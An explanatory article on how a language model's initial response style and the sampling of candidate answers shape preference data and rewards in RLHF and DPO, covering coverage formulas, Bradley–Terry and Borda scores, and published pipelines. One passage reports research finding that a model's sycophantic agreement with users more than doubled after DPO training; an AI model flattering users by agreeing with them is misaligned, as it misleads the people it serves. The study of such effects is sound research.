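# How a model's initial response style shapes the preferences it is later trained on

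## How preference data is gathered from a model's own answers

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these picks to adjust the model. Several large developers have run RLHF in rounds, with each improved model writing the answers for the next batch of comparisons.

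Raters, the people or models who make the comparisons, can only choose among answers that some model produced. Suppose the first model opens every reply with a compliment and writes every explanation as a bulleted list. In the early comparisons, both answers will have these features, so the rater's choices can't show that they would have preferred two plain paragraphs. Compliments and lists are part of a model's response style, which includes length, layout, tone, stock phrases and default stance, but not correctness. How much of the first style survives later rounds depends on the details of the training loop.

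### One round, step by step

Before any comparison, developers usually put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect demonstrations, which are sample requests with good answers attached, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The fine-tuned model is normally the starting model, which writes the answers for the first round of comparisons. It already has the style of whoever wrote the demonstrations, because it learns how long their answers run and how they apologise along with how to answer. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team collected 27,540 demonstrations from hired annotators. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own. The team also found that the choice of annotation vendor could markedly change how well the resulting model performed. This shows that it matters who writes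 the demonstrations, although the finding concerns performance and not style.

A round begins with a prompt, such as a rater asking how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws words one after another from those probabilities, so it can give a different answer each time. (A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely words come up.) The answers shown to a rater for one prompt form the candidate set, typically a pair. The sampling distribution gives the probability of drawing each answer for that set. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) writes this distribution as μ and assumes two independent draws, so the pair (i, j) comes up with probability μᵢμⱼ. Coverage is the chance that a given kind of answer appears in the candidate set. If the starting model nearly always writes lists,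 plain prose has low coverage.

The rater picks one of the two answers and sometimes grades how strong the preference is. This record contains much less than the rater's full preferences, which include opinions about answers the rater wasn't shown. Writers on alignment often use "human preferences" for the record, the full preferences, and the score that a developer later computes from the record.

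The usual way to compute that score is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how numbers relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The developer adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

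The reward model can now grade answers that no rater has read, and the developer uses it to update the language model. One method is rejection sampling, in which the language model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the selected answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the current model as the sampling distribution and the reward model as a filter. The filter can only select from the answers the current model writes. Another method is reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly generates answers, scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

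Without a constraint, this training tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, which here means a model that produces answers. The reference policy is often the fine-tuned model that training started from. The penalty is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference policy.

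Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on the recorded pairs directly. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, set out the calculation. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, let π be the new model's probability of an answer and π_ref the reference policy's. Then

ρ = β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)]

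and training pushes the model to make −log σ(ρ) small, where σ(ρ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ)) is the Bradley–Terry curve again. In effect the model's own shift away from the reference policy serves as the score. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1 the formula already gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning, and there is little left to correct. With β = 0.1 it gives 53%, and the push continues.

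The updated model then writes the candidates for the next round. In the method Yang and colleagues describe, the previous round's model writes N answers to each prompt, an annotator labels selected pairs, and the developer trains the next model on the labels. In their experiments on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, N was 8 and a fixed reward model labeled the pairs in place of a human annotator. The fine-tuned model remained the reference policy throughout, although the model writing the candidates changed each round. Chen and colleagues point out that other developers also replace the reference policy from time to time. Newer models then supply both the candidates and the reference policy.

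*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives a practical reason for collecting new comparisons each time instead of reusing the old ones. The first reward model has learned only from the starting model's answers, which mostly earn low scores, so its scores match human preferences less closely on the higher-scoring answers that a trained model writes.

Candidates that come from the model in training are on-policy data, and candidates from any other source are off-policy data. The same preference pairs can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built 378,301 on-policy preference pairs for its small OLMo 2 1B model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) then used those pairs to train a series of other models, and the pairs were off-policy for all of them.

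### Anthropic, Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earliest well-documented loops of this kind, which Anthropic ran. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate dataset for exposing weaknesses, they picked the more harmful one. The team prepared the starting model with context distillation instead of SFT, training it to behave without a prompt as it would after reading a set of sample dialogues. These dialogues served the same purpose as the demonstrations used in SFT.

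The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used only this starting model's answers. For another 52,000, the same model wrote several answers, usually 16, and an early reward model selected among them. The last 22,000 used answers from models trained with RLHF, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they combined the new comparisons with the old and trained a new model instead of continuing to train the last one. Apart from a very weak KL penalty, one week's model could therefore influence the next only through the data.

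Bai and colleagues also tested whether the source of the candidates matters when the amount of data is held constant. They trained one model on comparisons between the starting model's answers and another on an even mixture from all three sources, and crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. The loop therefore works as intended, at least for helpfulness. But the team expected the comparisons to become less varied, because RLHF tends to lower a model's entropy, the variety in what it writes. To partly offset this, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

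The reward model from the same work was trained only on model-written answers. Given two human-written replies to a question about US presidential elections, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The team thought the model's unfamiliarity with human-written text might explain the mistake, though a bias toward fluent prose would explain it too.

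Meta also collected preference data weekly for *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between replies from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures, making more than a million comparisons in total. Before each new version, the team collected fresh choices on the latest models' answers, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen. The team trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It used only rejection sampling at first and added PPO late in the sequence, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original policy. For rejection sampling, the team drew answers only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones, so the smaller models could pick up the largest model's habits.

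Up to V3, the answers for rejection sampling came only from the immediately preceding version of the model. V3 turned out to be worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines. Meta's team added the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training set, and they report that this fixed the problem. The evidence is anecdotal, since they give no figures and first diagnosed the problem by reading outputs. Still, it suggests why a wider pool of answers can help, because the reward model could not reward good rhymes that the latest version had stopped writing.

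*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's move to six rounds, each with a new reward model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO with β = 0.1. For each prompt, annotators compared answers from two models, which could differ in training data and recipe, and sometimes edited the preferred answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the best chat model so far generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model selected one. The reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO mostly used the newest batches so that the pairs would resemble the current model's answers.

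By the time Meta trained Llama 3, models were writing many of the answers used in supervised training, and their style carried over into the data. In the early rounds, Meta's team found too many emojis and exclamation points, and wrote rules to remove or modify those examples. They also reduced the share of examples with overused apologies ("I'm sorry", "I apologize"). Later they added instructions on tone and formatting to the prompts from which the model generated its training answers. This doesn't prove that the habits would have lasted if Meta had left them alone, but it shows that the developers did not rely on the raters' choices to remove them.

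### Who writes the candidates in a recent pipeline

Ai2's pipeline for its Olmo 3 models has some of the fullest public documentation among recent pipelines, and the model in training writes much less of the material. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training for the version that reasons at length before answering began with about 2.3 million demonstrations, a large share of them written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models from Chinese developers. Ai2 then filtered out mentions of other companies' models, excessive repetition, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters, which suggests the kinds of traits a model can leave in the demonstrations it writes.

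Other models also wrote the preference pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model from the same family about a fiftieth of the size. The method, delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so no rater had to compare the two. It is based on the idea that a model learns more from the contrast between the answers than from the quality of either. Ai2's results on a 7-billion-parameter development model support this. Training the model further to imitate the Qwen3 32B answers lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Olmo wrote its own candidate answers only in the last stage, reinforcement learning against automatic checks and a model acting as judge.

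According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data combines 125,000 such Qwen3 pairs with others in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The same researchers found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was higher after training on the Qwen3 pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone. This suggests that the source of the pairs influences the model's default stance, although the two datasets differ both in which models wrote the answers and in how the preferred answers were chosen.

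Using model size in place of a rater also has limits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) widened the pool to models from several families and found that size no longer predicted the quality of the answers.

So the response style that enters the loop doesn't have to come from an ancestor of the model being trained, as it did in Anthropic's loop. In Olmo 3, much of it comes from models that other companies built, which have their own styles from earlier training. Leading commercial developers publish much less about their current pipelines, which may differ from Olmo 3's.

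### Three claims about path dependence

A process is path dependent when its result depends on where it started or on the order of its steps, and not only on what the people steering it prefer. Suppose a family hires a cook who trained on pasta. Every evening the cook offers two dishes, sees which one the family takes, and cooks more like it. After a year the family eats excellent pasta, while a family next door with the same tastes eats excellent curry because its cook trained on curry.

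People who worry about a model's initial response style may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that the starting style fades slowly. Suppose a cook who usually makes pasta makes a curry once a month. The family chooses it every time, so the cook gradually makes curry more often. If so, the starting style affects how long the change takes but not the final style, and more rounds of training are enough to remove it. A developer who stops after three rounds may still release a model that has most of the old style.

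A model's initial style persists where raters are indifferent to it. Further rounds of training don't change it, because the recorded choices favor neither that style nor its alternatives. This doesn't harm the raters, but it might harm users with other tastes and anyone who would like different models to write differently.

The third claim is that the starting style permanently excludes alternatives that raters would have chosen. If the cook never makes a curry, the family's choices between pastas will never show that they want one, however many evenings they choose. A language model excludes answers only in practice, because it gives almost any text some tiny probability. But an answer that comes up once in a billion draws will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of a million pairs.

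An outsider could tell these cases apart by adding answers in the missing style to the comparisons. If raters are indifferent to the style, those answers will win about half the time. If raters prefer it, they will usually win, and the remaining question is whether the model would ever have produced them unprompted. Llama 2's loss of rhyming looks most like this last case, in which the comparisons leave out something raters prefer. However, rhyming is an ability rather than a style, and Meta could reverse the loss because it had kept the older answers.

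## What sampling leaves out of the comparison

Raters may never see an answer in plain paragraphs if the starting model rarely writes one and the candidate set is small.

Suppose the model answers a prompt in plain paragraphs with probability p. A single answer lacks the style with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n answers lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one has it is

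coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Developers usually show raters at most four answers. With four, raters will often see a style that the model uses a fifth of the time, but their chance of seeing a style drops quickly as it gets rarer.

| Chance of the style in one answer | Chance that it appears among four | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 14 |
| 2% | 7.8% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2,995 |

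The table uses the same p for every prompt. If the model instead writes plain paragraphs 20% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the average is still 2%, but coverage falls from 7.8% to 5.9%. Raters then have no chance to express a view on plain paragraphs for 90% of the prompts.

A large dataset partly makes up for this. With 100,000 prompts and four answers to each, a style that occurs in 0.1% of answers appears in about 400 candidate sets.

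Raters can show a preference for or against a style only if they also see an answer without it. If all four answers are in plain paragraphs, the choice between them doesn't show whether raters prefer plain paragraphs. If each answer has the style with probability p, a set of n answers includes some with it and some without it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ. For four answers, this is about 7.8% whether p is 98% or 2%, so a habit the starting model almost always has is as hard to learn about as one it almost never has.

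### What people chose and what 21 models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, but they looked at the values an answer expresses, not its length or layout. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, also produced a public dataset called Community Alignment.

To find out what people want, the researchers first had the polling company YouGov recruit nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), 15,000 in all. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of these prompts and picked a favorite from four short answers to each.

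One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to vary the values it expressed, and the researchers selected them by hand. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity.

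A choice scored 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced. The team averaged each participant's scores on each dimension. In all five countries the averages clustered around "balanced", but substantial numbers of people leaned clearly toward each combination of values. The countries looked much alike, and most of the disagreement was within countries.

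The team then gave the same prompts to 21 open and commercial models, sampling each model 20 times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more traditional or more survival-oriented than the balanced answer participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

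To compare people with models, the team took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure reflects people's average choices, so it doesn't mean the other 59% would dislike most of what the models write.

The 41% figure also depends on how the analysis treats the default answer. The main analysis leaves out every choice of that answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States, 51% in France and 35% in India. The team excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave people two options on that side and one on the other. But the default's popularity suggests that many people were content with the usual answer even when they had alternatives. When the team put these choices back, scores shifted toward self-expression, though a significant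 share of people in every country still leaned toward survival values. The finding that preferences vary is therefore more secure than the exact figure.

The more important result for preference training is that the models rarely gave traditional or survival-oriented answers. On average across the models, a set of four independently sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Under the coverage formula, these rates imply that about 4% of single answers were traditional and about 8.5% were survival-oriented. These estimates are rough because the rates differ between prompts and models.

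Zhang and colleagues then tried negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. They asked a single model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. With a 4% chance of traditional values per answer, independent sampling would need about 23 answers to reach 60%.

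### Training on narrow and wide candidate sets

Low coverage matters only if it prevents a model from learning what raters want. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset that they describe as the most diverse open one. They built three versions of the data, which differed in where the four candidate answers came from:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently.
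- PRISM's original answers, sampled independently from 21 models.
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with negatively correlated sampling.

A GPT-4o judge replaced the raters. For each of the four values, it picked the answer in each set that best expressed that value. The team used these picks to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, by four methods. The simplest put ten prompts with their chosen answers into the model's instructions. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training favors those that score above the group's average. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the adapted model expressed the value no better than the original did.

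The results for the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO show the general pattern:

| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the three methods that retrain the model as rising from close to chance to around 70–90%, but some results fall outside that range. Supervised fine-tuning of the larger model toward secular-rational values reached only 55%, even with the more varied candidates. Giving the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented answers left it at 43%, worse than no change.

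The rows for secular-rational and self-expression values are evidence that contrast matters as well as coverage. The models already wrote many answers expressing these values, so the judge could easily find one to prefer, but independent sampling lacked a clearly different answer for it to reject. With negatively correlated sampling, the win rate for secular-rational values rose from 53% to 70%.

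The GRPO results are harder to interpret. Training sometimes broke the model, and with weak penalties on the 21-model data it learned to answer "no" to almost everything. The team therefore chose the penalty strength, β, separately for each combination of model, value and dataset. They often used a larger β with the independently sampled data, which by itself would reduce the apparent learning. DPO used the same β in all but one combination of model and value, so its results are a cleaner test of the candidates.

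Because the same judge labeled the training pairs and graded the results, the experiment tests whether training can recover a known preference from a given set of candidates, not how well the adapted models would please people. On 120 pairs that the team labeled by hand, the judge was right about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Its mistakes can't easily explain the gap between the datasets, since it labeled all three.

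The coverage formula applies to any feature of an answer, including its layout, but extending the result to response style is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not train models to prefer shorter answers or fewer lists. Some of their examples do repeat a style. All four independently sampled answers from GPT-4o to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" began with "Of course!", and most then asked what was on the user's mind. The negatively correlated answers opened in four different ways, and one suggested spending five minutes on the task instead.

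### Why temperature and extra models added little

Raising the temperature makes the odds between possible next words more even. If one word is 50 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about 7 times as likely at temperature 2. This makes answers more varied, but it applies to every word, and most changes of wording don't change the style. The model might write "Sure!" instead of "Of course!" and then continue in the same friendly tone and ask the same question.

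Zhang and colleagues compared temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values expressed. They did not report results for temperatures above 1, where a style that depends on one early word might become more common, but where wrong and incoherent words also become more likely.

Using several models helps only if their habits differ. With one answer from each of four models, coverage is

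1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If four models each use a style 2% of the time and each gives one answer, the chance that at least one answer uses the style is 7.8%, the same as with four answers from one such model. If one of the four models uses the style half the time, the chance rises to 53%. A developer would therefore gain more from one unusual model than from many similar ones.

Evidence suggests that unusual models are scarce. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In the training experiment, using PRISM's 21 models instead of a single Llama model somewhat improved results on the values that the Llama model rarely expressed, from 49% to 56% for traditional values and from 51% to 62% for survival values. A single model given a different instruction did much better than either.

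### How the range of sampled answers moves

So far p has been fixed. In a training loop, each update changes the model that writes the next candidates, so a style that is rare in the first round can become common.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

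π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose that plain paragraphs earn a reward 1 higher than lists, that the reward model has learned this correctly, and that β = 0.5. One complete update multiplies the odds of plain paragraphs by e², or about 7.4. If 2% of answers were in plain paragraphs before the update, 13% are afterward, and the chance that at least one of four sampled answers uses them rises from 7.8% to 43%. If the developer then makes the updated model the reference policy and repeats the process, the share rises to 53% and the chance to 95%. A style that begins at 0.1% passes 50% in the fourth round. This example illustrates only the mildest of the three claims about path dependence, that the starting style fades slowly.

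If the original model remains the reference policy, the ideal result stays at 13% no matter how many rounds follow. New comparisons can correct the reward model's estimates, but the penalty still pulls the model toward its original response style.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument for DPO. When the candidates always come from a fixed model, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is larger when that model covers the best answers poorly. With on-policy data, a first batch of about C comparisons is enough to move the model toward better answers. The next batch then has better coverage and the model learns more from it, without any bonus for unusual answers. But if C is in the millions, the developer may never collect a first batch large enough for the improvement to begin.

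Training updates can also narrow the range of answers a model produces. Researchers in mathematics and programming often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is the coverage formula applied to correct answers instead of a style. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reviews studies in which reinforcement learning improved the success rate of a single answer but lowered pass@k when k was large. Some correct answers that the earlier model could produce had become too rare to appear. A style could become too rare in the same way if training strengthens the model's common habits before raters have seen that style often enough to choose it.

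Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, looked for the point at which a behavior becomes too rare to learn. They rewarded models for producing one exact sentence, a film quote about life and a box of chocolates. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a penalty for length. A 7-billion-parameter model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quote made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't establish a precise threshold. But the team also used fine-tuning to raise or lower the starting probability. Models fine-tuned to produce the quote learned quickly, and models fine-tuned to avoid it failed because they never produced it and so never earned the reward.

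Clay and colleagues also tried a reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quote. They report that when rewards give partial credit like this, a model can learn a behavior that it almost never produced at the start. It can improve a little at a time, and each improvement makes the next one more likely.

Many features of style allow such gradual progress. An answer can have eight bullet points, or five, or two, and a rater who dislikes lists may pick the one with fewer each time. Other features may have no intermediate steps that raters would reward. For example, raters might enjoy an answer written as a dialogue but find one stray line of dialogue in an explanation odd. These examples are extrapolations from a toy task in which the reward came from an exact formula rather than from anyone's preferences.

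A reward model can also give high scores to answers unlike any in its training data. In the simplified setting that Foster and colleagues study, the difference in reward between two answers is a weighted sum of the differences between their features. Suppose all the candidates are between 300 and 500 words long and raters consistently choose the shorter one. A reward model of this kind learns a negative weight for length, so it scores a 100-word answer above everything the raters read. Reinforcement learning can then push the language model toward 100-word answers before anyone has compared one.

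This can move a model beyond the range of its early data, but it may also move it too far, since the raters might like 250 words best. It also doesn't work for a feature that never varies. If both answers in every pair open with a compliment, the compliment cancels out of every difference, so the choices provide no information about its weight.

### When rare answers remain out of reach

Foster and colleagues ask how much work it takes to find good answers that the reference policy seldom writes. They measure the difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

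C = the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of π*(answer) / π_ref(answer)

Here π* is the best possible model after accounting for the KL penalty. If π* gives an answer a probability of 50% and the reference policy gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 500. C is roughly the number of answers a developer must draw before a very good one turns up by chance.

The simplest approach is to sample from the current model, collect ratings and update, as an on-policy version of DPO does. In the worst case, the number of ratings this needs grows with C. In theory, methods designed to find informative answers need far fewer ratings. The number depends on how many features matter and how accurate the result has to be, but not on C. However, no one knows how to run these methods efficiently in general.

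Foster and colleagues prove that some of this computation is unavoidable. In their hardest cases, any method must either obtain ratings for at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to limits set by β and the number of features. In the proof, a single excellent answer is hidden among many. A developer can search blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially longer as the number of features grows, or keep sampling from the reference policy until the answer appears. Good coverage is therefore necessary to keep computation manageable, even when the number of ratings would be manageable without it.

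This difference matters because human ratings usually cost much more than model-written answers. The same researchers propose a method, SpannerSampling, that generates many answers but requests ratings only for pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs did not cover. The number of answers still grows with C, but the number of ratings doesn't. If a style appears in 0.1% of answers, a developer could generate several thousand answers to a prompt and show raters a handful. If it appears in one in a billion, generating enough answers is impractical. Foster and colleagues also show, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, that changing the training objective can't achieve the same efficiency unless the method also changes how it selects answers.

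Some experimental evidence supports deliberate selection. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that choosing answers for their novelty worked better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task it tested, although those tasks had checkable solutions.

Why an answer is rare also matters. Suppose the best model is only twice as likely as the reference policy to choose the right word at each step. Over 30 words the ratio grows to 2³⁰, about a billion. Sampling whole answers would be hopeless, even though no single step is difficult. Foster and colleagues show that a method can exploit this by exploring from partly written answers, provided that the best model has a suitable form. In ordinary preference collection, the model writes each answer from beginning to end, so raters see only complete answers, in which the small differences have already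 multiplied.

The KL penalty sets a separate limit. If rewards span a range R, training can't raise the probability of any answer by more than a factor of e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion would reach at most about one in 45,000 after ideal training, even if the developer knew exactly how much raters would like it. More comparisons won't make the answer common unless the developer lowers β or replaces the reference policy.

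Other theoretical work supports this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that, when only the final answer earns a reward, any training method may in the worst case need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) draws on Foster and colleagues to argue that current reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do. These results cover the hardest cases and mainly concern problems such as finding a proof. Response style is often easier to learn because many different answers can share a style, so a rater doesn't need to find one exact text, and a preference learned on one prompt may carry over to others. Foster and colleagues also assume a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network.

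The barrier also depends on the prompt. Foster and colleagues build their hardest cases around a single prompt, but an answer that is rare under one prompt may be common under another. When Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values, traditional answers appeared four times as often in the candidate sets, with no change to the model. The models could already write those answers but seldom did by default. Similarly, a starting model that writes plain paragraphs once in a thousand answers may write them nearly every time when asked.

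## How the learned reward depends on which answers were compared

Even when raters see every style many times, the proportions in which the styles appear can affect the learned reward. Two developers could hire the same raters, show them the same kinds of answers in different proportions, and end up with reward models that give different styles the highest score.

### When the proportions make no difference

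How often raters compare each pair of answers doesn't affect the learned reward if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and there are plenty of comparisons. Suppose three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. A reward model with the same three scores matches the raters' win rate for every pair. Showing raters one pair ten times as often as another doesn't change any win rate, so the same scores still fit best.

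*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, training recovers the win rate of every pair in the data if some set of scores reproduces every win rate and the reward model is flexible enough to represent those scores. The comparisons also need to connect all the answers. If raters compared lists only with lists and prose only with prose, the gap between lists and prose would remain unknown. With limited data, the choice of pairs also affects how quickly the estimates improve.

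### What happens when the Bradley–Terry model is false

If no set of scores matches all the win rates, the reward model has to get some of them wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, training minimizes the sum over all pairs of

(how often the pair appears) × KL(raters' win rate ‖ predicted win rate)

An error on a common pair therefore adds more to the training loss than the same error on a rare one, and changing the mix of pairs changes which errors add the least.

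Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward can depend on the sampling distribution, even with unlimited data. If the best Bradley–Terry reward for one sampling distribution predicts the wrong win rate for even one pair of answers, then another distribution over the same answers has a different best reward.

The proof relies on the fact that the best reward, though it can be wrong about individual pairs, always gives the correct average win rate for each answer against opponents drawn from the sampling distribution. Suppose the reward overstates how often a list beats plain prose, and the developer makes plain prose more common among the sampled answers. The overstatement then has more weight in the list's average, so the old reward predicts an average that is too high. The best reward for the new distribution must get that average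 right, so it can't be the old one.

This average win rate is the Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar rule for elections in the 18th century. If μ(z) is the probability of drawing answer z, then

Borda(y) = Σ μ(z) × P(y beats z), summed over all answers z

An answer drawn against itself counts as a tie, with a win rate of 0.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the theorem that the best Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. All the answers face the same mix of opponents, and a higher reward raises an answer's predicted win rate against each of them, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher reward.

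The theorem applies to a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. It assumes that the reward model can give each answer its own score and that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real pipelines often break the last assumption. Llama 2's annotators, for example, compared answers from two variants of the model. Two answers may then have been compared with different sets of answers, so the one with the higher average win rate does not necessarily get the higher reward.

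How developers pair answers can also affect how well the trained model serves its users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average benefit users get from a trained model with the most they could have got from any model equally close to the reference policy. When the choice of one answer in a pair affects the choice of the other, there is no limit, in the worst case, to how far RLHF can fall short of that maximum.

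### An example with three answers

The theorem of Munos and colleagues shows that the scores can change, but it doesn't show that the ranking can. The ranking does change in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Raters compare three answers to the same prompt: plain prose (A), a bulleted list (B) and rambling prose (C).

- A beats B 60% of the time.
- A beats C 55% of the time.
- B beats C 95% of the time.

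Raters might prefer plain prose to a tidy list 60% of the time, the list to rambling prose 95% of the time, and plain prose to rambling prose only 55% of the time. This could happen if rambling prose looks much like plain prose at a glance, but its faults become obvious next to a list. Plain prose is the majority favorite because it beats both alternatives, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these numbers. Under that model, the first two rates imply that plain prose beats rambling prose about 97% of the time.

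If the starting model writes plain prose, lists and rambling prose equally often, the list's Borda score is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.617. If it writes 45% plain prose, 45% lists and 10% rambling prose, the score falls to 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.50.

| Answer | Borda score, equal shares | Borda score, shares of 45/45/10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, plain prose | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B, bulleted list | 0.617 | 0.50 |
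| C, rambling prose | 0.333 | 0.275 |

The learned reward ranks the list first when each kind of answer makes up an equal share of the data, but it ranks plain prose first when rambling answers are rarer. The raters have the same preferences in both cases, and every kind of answer appears in the data.

A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the mix with equal shares predicts that the list beats plain prose 57% of the time, although raters choose the list only 40% of the time. Fitted to the 45/45/10 mix, it predicts that plain prose wins 55% of the time. Training magnifies the difference: with β = 0.1, ideal training on the first reward multiplies the odds of a list relative to plain prose by about 19, while ideal training on the second multiplies the odds of plain prose relative to a list by about 8.

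The order of A and B depends only on the share of rambling answers. If that share is c, the list comes first when

c × (0.95 − 0.55) > (1 − c) × (0.60 − 0.50)

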